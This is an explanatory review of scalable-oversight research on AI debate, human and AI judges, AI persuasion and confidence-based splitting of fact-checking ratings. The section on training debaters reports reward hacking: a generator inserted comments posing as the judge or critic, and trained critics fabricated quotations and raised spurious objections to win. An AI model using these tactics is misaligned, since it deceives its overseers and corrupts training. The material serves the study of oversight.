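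Models also have biases that may differ from those of people. The judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols. Randomising the order stops this bias from consistently favouring the right or the wrong answer. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models prefer text from their own family. All the debaters in the main experiments were Gemini models, so such a preference could not favour one side there, but it makes the Elo comparison harder to interpret.

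These differences could make the results understate how well people would judge, since people may be better than GPT-3.5 at following an argument. In other respects, the experiment probably made judging too easy. Gemini 1.5 Pro was far from superhuman at many tasks, and its developers had trained it to be honest, which may have made it bad at lying. A capable system that wanted to deceive its judge might argue for the wrong answer much more convincingly. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments.

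The theory also concerns debaters trained to win, whereas these models only followed instructions to debate and received no training from the verdicts. The study therefore shows how much information a judge could get from debaters without this training.

### Extensions with newer models

Kenton and colleagues did not release their code with the paper. Later researchers have built related experiments with newer models, but none of the experiments described here repeats all nine tasks.

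*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debate experiment on the 2024 set-up and used questions from TruthfulQA. The judge's performance rose with its general capability, while the debaters' performance stayed about the same. This is encouraging if developers can keep improving the judge, but less so if the judge is human, because people's abilities will not grow with each new generation of models.

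*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the closest test with 2026 models. It tests the hard case, in which the judge can see everything, and uses open consultancy as the baseline so that no system has to defend an answer it believes is false. Many older tests had become too easy for current models or contained too many mistakes, so the study used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was right.

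The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate improved this score for three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
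| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

These gains look much larger than any the 2024 study found on closed tasks, partly because of the choice of score. In the example of 100 questions above, both judges were right 84% of the time, but the judge who accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of about 46 out of 100, and the one who caught half the mistakes would have about 70. Macro-F1 therefore rewards catching mistakes, which open debate already helped judges do in 2024. Elasky and colleagues defend this emphasis by arguing that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three successful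 pairs, debate cut the rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of rejecting right ones about the same. That is a better result than in 2024, when open debate also made judges somewhat less accurate about right answers.

The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not predict where debate would help. It was 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, which benefited, and 8.7 points for the gpt-oss pair, which did not. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges checked the solutions far less often once a critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony to summarise. Because they tested only five pairs, the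 researchers regard this explanation as a hypothesis, and they note that the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and neither had cutting the number of rounds in the 2024 study. One independent critique provided most of the benefit using fewer resources. This is good evidence for showing a judge an AI-written critique, the step below debate among the methods that Shah and colleagues describe. It is weaker evidence for debate itself, though the experiment did not cover training, where rebuttals might still matter.

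Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the collaborative protocol did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the two stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. This fits the 2024 study, in which Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate. But cooperating models could agree on a false answer, and Irving and colleagues made debate competitive to avoid that risk.

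## Debate with human judges and with trained debaters

Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study, gained nothing from debate, and a person judging a far more capable system might gain nothing either. Irving and Askell considered this possibility in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describing debate as amplifying the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate should help a biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater points out the bias, or a judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones to check. But a judge who readily accepts misleading evidence for what they already believe will reward whichever debater supplies it, so training would produce debaters skilled at exploiting the judge.

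### Why debate may need a minimum level of judging ability

If debate amplifies both good and bad judgement, there should be a threshold of ability above which judges reach better verdicts with debate than without it, and below which they reach worse ones. Irving and Askell presented this as an intuition that could be wrong. There might be a very wide range of ability in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms, or the threshold might vary so much that even strong judges fall below it on many questions. Irving and Askell also did not know which side of the threshold people are on, so they called for experiments with people.

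Language models could not yet hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters too. They listed what a useful experiment would need. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The full case for the right answer must be too long for one debater to write out. The judge must also be able to check something, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be pointless. Liars must not give themselves away in ways that an AI system would not, such as by taking longer to reply.

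In an informal trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, Irving and Askell fixed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

### What happened when people judged debates

In the first larger experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. Kenton and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on training debaters that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy on QuALITY, the reading test that most later experiments also used.

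Longer debates gave better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people judge both human debaters and GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same reading test. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 model and did not hide a text from the judge.

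| Study | Human judges | Debaters | Task | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Drawn from a group of 19 who also debated | People | Questions about a hidden story | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | Same group | GPT-4 | Questions about a hidden story | No different from consultancy | |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | GPT-4-Turbo | Questions about a hidden story | 88% | 78% after consultancy, 60% without help |
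| Carro and colleagues | About 92 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Little-known science and technology | 57.6% | 41.3% before the debate |

All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies are not directly comparable across studies because the judges and question difficulty differed.

### Why human debaters helped and GPT-4 did not

Michael and colleagues recruited 12 members of New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. In each round, the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story in verified quotations. The judges had almost no way to guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began with a probability between 45% and 55%.

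The judge decided when to stop, and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they continued the debate. After one extra round, a judge who gave the correct answer 90% would score about −0.20, and one who gave it 10% would score about −3.37. The rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence, and the small charge for each round discourages them from continuing until the debaters have revealed the whole story.

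Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence, so having an opponent helped judges reach better answers with less reading.

The judges' mistakes suggest why the debaters' skill matters. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater should do less often. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at obscuring it.

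This could explain the result with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model did not yet argue well enough to help in debate, or deceive well enough to do much damage in consultancy. They also say that better instructions might have brought out more of its ability. Their comparison is weaker because they did not run all the conditions over the same period. Debates began in February 2023, but they developed the consultancy condition only in June and added the AI debaters partway through. Practice should have favoured the later consultancies, but other changes over those months could have affected the results in either direction.

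### Stronger debaters and selected judges

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and then choose the most persuasive one. Their human judges scored within a few points of people who could read the whole story. Such readers had scored 89% on the test's hard questions. They would probably have done better on the questions Khan and colleagues selected, because every reader with unlimited time had answered those correctly.

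Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people as judges, then kept the 21 who did best in a test phase. They selected people who agreed with other judges and gave good explanations, without using the answer key. Irving and Askell had hoped for such a filter, because developers will have no answer key for the questions on which they most need debate. They compared good judges to "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events more accurately than many professionals, and wondered whether researchers could find or train "superjudges". The 88% result reflects what selected judges can do more than what the average person can, and people who agree with each other may share blind spots.

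All the judges in these debates about stories also had no access to the text that the debaters could quote, so debate may have helped mostly by supplying evidence. In 2024, Rein, who co-wrote the 2023 study, reported mostly negative results from debates about computer code.

### A 2026 test without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each one. They recruited 507 people online for five versions of the experiment. About half the participants in each version began with a false general belief about their topic.

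For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The participant would choose between this false claim about the policy and the true one, that it restricted an existing market. They would then read a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and choose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

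These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had answered at random the second time. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could also easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but it does not show that people can reliably judge such debates.

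Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with a general position, such as the claim that supersonic airliners never existed. This stopped the two debaters from drifting towards the same view in different words. But it may also have made the lies easier to spot, because the dishonest debater couldn't make a narrower false claim that would have been harder to refute.

When another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one, 58.4% answered correctly. This was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that the correction carried over to the rest of the topic.

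### Whether several judges do better than one

If single judges are only slightly better than chance, a group might still be useful. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote amplifies small differences in ability. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time, so voting helps only when the judges are right more than half the time.

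Carro and colleagues tested this by combining their participants' answers into group decisions. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant, but they came from a reanalysis of the existing answers, so they don't independently support the main result.

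In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Results from panels of language models also suggest caution about discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Judges who make different mistakes may be able to correct each other, but identical judges tend to follow the majority, whether or not it is right.

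### What the results suggest about the threshold

Carro and colleagues also had single language models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Three small open models also became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

This fits the idea that debate can harm a judge who is too weak, but the relevant ability can't simply be knowledge of the subject. Gemma-3-4B answered far more questions correctly before the debate than the human participants did, but the debate erased that advantage. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, too, people were more accurate than language models under every protocol. A judge seems to need the ability to test a claim before believing it, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate failed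 when judges did not check the critic's claims.

Human judges therefore look more promising than the results with the weakest models suggest. But a threshold found with one set of debaters may not hold for another, since better debaters can make false claims that are harder for the judge to test.

### What training debaters to win adds

Irving and Askell asked whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Experiments with untrained debaters cannot answer this, because a dishonest debater may lose only for lack of practice. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 drafts, which improves the arguments a little but does not let the model learn new tactics.

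In self-play, a model debates copies of itself and learns from the verdicts, so over many debates it can discover which arguments work on the judge, including dishonest ones. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters this way on the QuALITY test, assigning them the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. The gain was small, but as the theory predicts, debaters became more informative to the judge as they learned to win.

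At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters to find out whether debate would stop a model from learning to fool its judge, a form of specification gaming called reward hacking. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As the generator, it wrote a solution to a mathematics problem about as hard as those in competitions for strong secondary-school students. As the critic, it looked for errors in the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the answer was correct.

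The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results, because developers would have no key for the tasks where they need debate. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model with the same judge but no critic.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. It began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

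With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the generator kept most of the accuracy it had gained. The peak accuracies on problems outside the training set were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. This seems right, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

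The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had a single run with the answer key. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half the training went towards solving problems.

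### The tactics that trained critics learned

Training did not make the critic honest. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its criticisms identified steps the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

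The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. It made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal from the generator kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Extra rounds made no measurable difference in the 2024 study, which used untrained debaters. Rebuttals may therefore become useful only once critics have learned to mislead the judge, or when the judge is too weak to notice that it is being misled.

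A further experiment suggests that knowing the truth and persuading a judge of it are separate skills. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have kept its first verdict regardless of what the critic said.

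Other attempts at training have had less success. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics. The generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of several drafts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic helped little.

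All of Google DeepMind's results on trained debaters come from experiments with a language-model judge and problems that have definite answers. Its fact-checking study included a debate condition with human raters but did not train the debaters by this method. On a question of policy or ethics, the judge has no calculation to check, and a fabricated criticism might be much harder to expose.

### Whether stronger models will simply persuade the judge

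A sufficiently persuasive system might win a debate regardless of which answer it defended, and recent evidence shows that AI can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

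AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions. Many of them then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still moved people's views 4.1 points less than the AI did. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed.

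The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Most of the persuasive effect faded within five to ten months, but this would not help in training, where the judge's verdict is used immediately.

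These results are a serious warning about letting a single AI system argue for its own work, but they don't test debate. Nobody in the conversations was assigned to answer the AI, so a false claim went unchallenged unless the person doubted it. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how far people's political positions shifted, and had no answer key for checking whether they shifted towards the truth. Their set-up is closest to consultancy, where Khan and colleagues likewise found that more persuasive AI led to less accurate verdicts.

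Khan and colleagues gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers, *C*, and another for defending incorrect ones, *I*. The ratings are like those in the 2024 study, but the formula uses 400 instead of 500. When two equally able debaters meet, the correct side's chance of winning depends only on the gap between *C* and *I*, which measures how much better each debater argues for the truth than for a falsehood.

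If *C* is 100 and *I* is 0, the correct side wins 64% of the time. If the system becomes 300 points more persuasive on both sides, the ratings are 400 and 300, and the correct side still wins 64% of the time. If *C* instead rises by 400 and *I* by 300, the gap grows to 200 points and the correct side wins 76% of the time. Greater persuasiveness therefore doesn't harm a debate as long as it doesn't help the incorrect side more than the correct side.

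Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, judged by a language model. The debaters could quote verified passages from the story, and the most persuasive was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. In the 2024 Google DeepMind study, that advantage showed no clear trend on tasks without a hidden text. The tournament's encouraging result may therefore depend on giving judges evidence that neither side can fake.

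Debate protocols also limit the large number of claims that made AI so persuasive in conversation. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per turn, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic, which otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. But AI can still persuade people with short messages. The limited AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment matched the coached debaters, who shifted people's views by almost ten points.

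An equally able opponent does not remove the danger either. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the critic that invented quotations fooled the weakened judge even though its opponent was another copy of the same model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compared debate with three other oversight games. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

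The experiments have not yet combined the two most worrying conditions, human judges and trained debaters. Khan et al. and Carro et al. used human judges but did not train their debaters, while Kenton et al. trained debaters but used a language model as the judge. A debater trained with human judges could learn which false claims people tend not to check, and its opponent would have to explain the error within the same word limit.

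## Splitting ratings between people and an AI rater by confidence

As an alternative to debate, developers can collect separate ratings from people and an AI rater, then choose which to use for each case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues call this hybridization and test it on fact-checking. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the figures below come from its latest revision.

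The goal was complementarity, in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is hard to achieve when the AI is already the better rater, because giving cases to a less accurate rater normally lowers accuracy. The method therefore has to find the cases where people do better.

The 1,918 sentences in the test came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. A rater sees the user's request and the whole answer, and judges whether one sentence in it is accurate. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that "these elements" fertilise algae. The rater has to look back to learn that these are phosphorus and nitrogen, then check the claim online.

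The researchers measured accuracy against golden labels, the answers they treated as correct. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority judgment became the label. The researchers dropped any sentence that any of the three thought contained nothing to check. The online panel whose accuracy they were measuring gave about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

### How the AI rater reaches a rating

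The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps, which the paper illustrates with a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. Here, one claim is that strawberries contain vitamin C, and the other is that they contain a large share of what a person needs each day.
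2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim, and keeps searching until it has enough.
3. It selects the most relevant passages and quotes them word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim. An adult needs 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg, so the second claim holds.
5. It rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

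The researchers ran this process 50 times for each sentence and discarded runs whose output did not follow the required format, which left about 33 on average. The AI's rating was the one that most of the remaining runs gave, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave it. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence accurate and 13 rate it inaccurate, the AI's rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two possible ratings.

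This measures how consistent the AI's answers are, which may differ from how often they are right. If every run found the same misleading web page, the AI would be wrong with a confidence of 1. On these sentences, though, its confidence was fairly well calibrated, and its accuracy rose as more runs agreed.

### What people added on 280 sentences

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote in this experiment, which is still below the AI.) Jain and colleagues then used the human vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, and kept the AI's rating everywhere else. This gave people 280 sentences, or about 15% of the total. The table shows the approximate number of correct ratings, worked out from the reported percentages:

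| Who rates | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rates everything | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People rate the 280 | 200 (71.3%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were right on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI was, which raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant 1.6 percentage points (p = 0.012). Splitting the ratings also took far less human work than having people rate everything.

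The method worked because two conditions held. First, the AI's confidence indicated where it was likely to be wrong. The researchers call this good calibration, but calibration alone is not enough. An AI rater that reported 87.7% confidence in every sentence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which sentences to give to people. Its confidence also has to be lower on the sentences it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

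The second condition is that people and the AI did not make all the same mistakes. If people had also been right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, giving those sentences to people would not have improved accuracy, however well the AI's confidence predicted its own accuracy.

The size of the human advantage is somewhat uncertain because the golden labels also came from people. The sentences on which the AI was unsure may include many ambiguous ones, where both groups of people could make the same mistake and the AI could avoid it. Each such mistake would mark the raters right and the AI wrong, so about 15 wrong labels of this kind among the 280 would account for the whole advantage. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. The scoring also put the human raters at a disadvantage in one way, because they could answer that a sentence needed no assessment,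 and that answer always counted as wrong.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

The idea of letting a model pass on difficult cases is much older than language models. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes among the answers it gives, but also fewer answers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to choose the threshold so that the error rate very probably stays below a chosen limit. They tried this on a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With the limit set at 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

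By the same measure, the fact-checking AI answers 85% of the sentences with an error rate of 7.6%, compared with 12.3% when it has to answer them all.

Selective prediction takes no account of what happens to the cases the model passes on. Suppose *s* is 1 if the model passes on a case and 0 if it answers. The usual training objective gives each case the cost

(1 − *s*) × (the model's error) + *s* × γ,

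where γ is a fixed charge for passing. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed charge with the error that the human decision-maker would make on that case. They called the result learning to defer. If the person is equally reliable on every case, it amounts to selective prediction.

The difference matters when people also do badly on some cases. Madras and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Selective prediction would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

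The same could happen in fact-checking. Suppose an AI checks 100 claims about chemistry and 100 about local restaurants. It is right on 60% of each group and has the same low confidence in every answer. People are right on 50% of the chemistry claims and 80% of the restaurant claims. A system with a confidence threshold would send all 200 claims to people, who would get 130 right. A system that had learned to defer would send people only the restaurant claims and leave the chemistry claims to the AI, for a total of 140 right.

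Jain and colleagues used a method that lies between the two. Like selective prediction, it relies only on the AI's confidence, but they chose the threshold that made people and AI most accurate together. Madras and colleagues describe a similar use of thresholds as a simple way of learning to defer. Developers can apply this method to an existing model without retraining the model, but the method can't distinguish the chemistry claims from the restaurant claims.

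### How well the threshold holds up

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold by trying different values on the 1,918 sentences, then reported the accuracy on those same sentences. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the threshold to chance features of the data, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. Choosing only one number limits this kind of error, but the gain is about 30 sentences, which is small enough for the error to matter.

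A later round of human ratings provides a partial check on the threshold. The raters had become more experienced, and their average individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. With the same threshold of 0.62, combining the AI's ratings with the new human majority votes gave the right answer on 90.3% of the sentences, compared with 90.4% at 0.70, the best threshold for the new ratings. So the threshold did not depend on one particular set of human ratings. But the sentences and the AI's ratings were the same as before, so any luck in which sentences the AI got wrong would also affect this result.

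Two follow-up studies in 2026 set their thresholds on one group of cases and measured accuracy on another. Jain led both, so they are not independent replications, but they are more credible because they report disappointing results for a method he helped develop.

The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini as the AI rater. The tasks included expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the best combination of human and AI ratings was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. The researchers estimated their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

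One reason for the small gain is that the second condition was mostly not met. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, but people without assistance were right only 28.4% of the time. The questions the AI was unsure about were hard for people too. In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI when it was unsure, perhaps because anyone with a search engine can, given time, check a claim about lakes, while few people can answer a graduate-level physics question.

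In the second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people could have added more to the AI rater's accuracy. The study covered 3,957 cases, including unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which a model might be lying. Majority votes of unassisted people were right in 62.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet was right in 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong in 12.7% of cases, so using the human vote in only those cases would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

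The methods the researchers tried captured almost none of this. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human rating, splitting the ratings was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better single source throughout. Even this figure overstates their performance, because for each combination the researchers counted whichever rule did best on the test cases.

The weak point of splitting ratings by confidence was the confidence signal. The researchers measured it with AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the first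 follow-up, the AI's confidence scored about 0.5 on the deception tasks, so splitting those cases by a confidence threshold would have been no better than splitting them at random.

### Mistakes the AI is confident about

A confidence threshold doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280 sentences sent to people, so people did not review the other 125 or so, more than half of the AI's mistakes.

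Developers could raise the threshold, but people would then also rate more sentences that the AI had rated correctly, and would get some of them wrong. When people rated every sentence in the later round of ratings, their accuracy was 85.8%, lower than the AI's.

A model trained on these ratings could learn to exploit such mistakes, as it could with any AI judge. The fact-checking study measured accuracy on a fixed set of sentences, so it could not show whether this would happen.

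One possible remedy is to use the human raters' confidence too. Jain and colleagues collected it but left it out of their analysis. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a rule that uses the person's answer only if the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the person's is above another. Another rule takes the answer of whichever source is more confident, after rescaling the two scores to make them comparable. Under this rule, a person could in principle overrule a confident AI, but only if the person was even more confident. On the full test set, the rules with thresholds used the AI's answer for between 93% and 99% of the questions.

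Another approach is to look for signs of error inside the model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to predict whether its answer was right. It also trained an added component to make the same prediction from the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. Another set of probes used only the question to predict whether to rely on the person or the AI, which comes closest to learning to defer. These methods helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and none consistently beat the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They require access to a model's internals, which Google DeepMind has for its own models but most outside researchers lack.

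Developers could also ignore confidence and assign each case to a person or the AI based on its content. The first follow-up found some patterns in which kinds of cases each judged correctly. On one set of deception tasks, people were good at noticing attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. On another, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

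In the second follow-up, the researchers gave patterns like these to a language model and had it decide who should rate each case. This method found more cases where people could correct the AI than one based on how often the AI's answers agreed, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong human ones. On the deception tasks, both methods missed many of the same human corrections.

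## When AI assistance helps or misleads human raters

Splitting ratings by confidence leaves people to check the hardest sentences on their own. Developers could also show them what the AI found, such as web pages, quotations or an explanation. Google DeepMind calls this rater assistance. It might not help, because the AI was less accurate than unaided people on the 280 low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

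Raters can over-rely on AI assistance by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by failing to use it when it is right. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers pointed out that a rise in average accuracy can conceal both problems. Raters may improve overall but do worse than they would have alone when the AI is wrong, which is when developers most need them.

### Why teams often do worse than the AI alone

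*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

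On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

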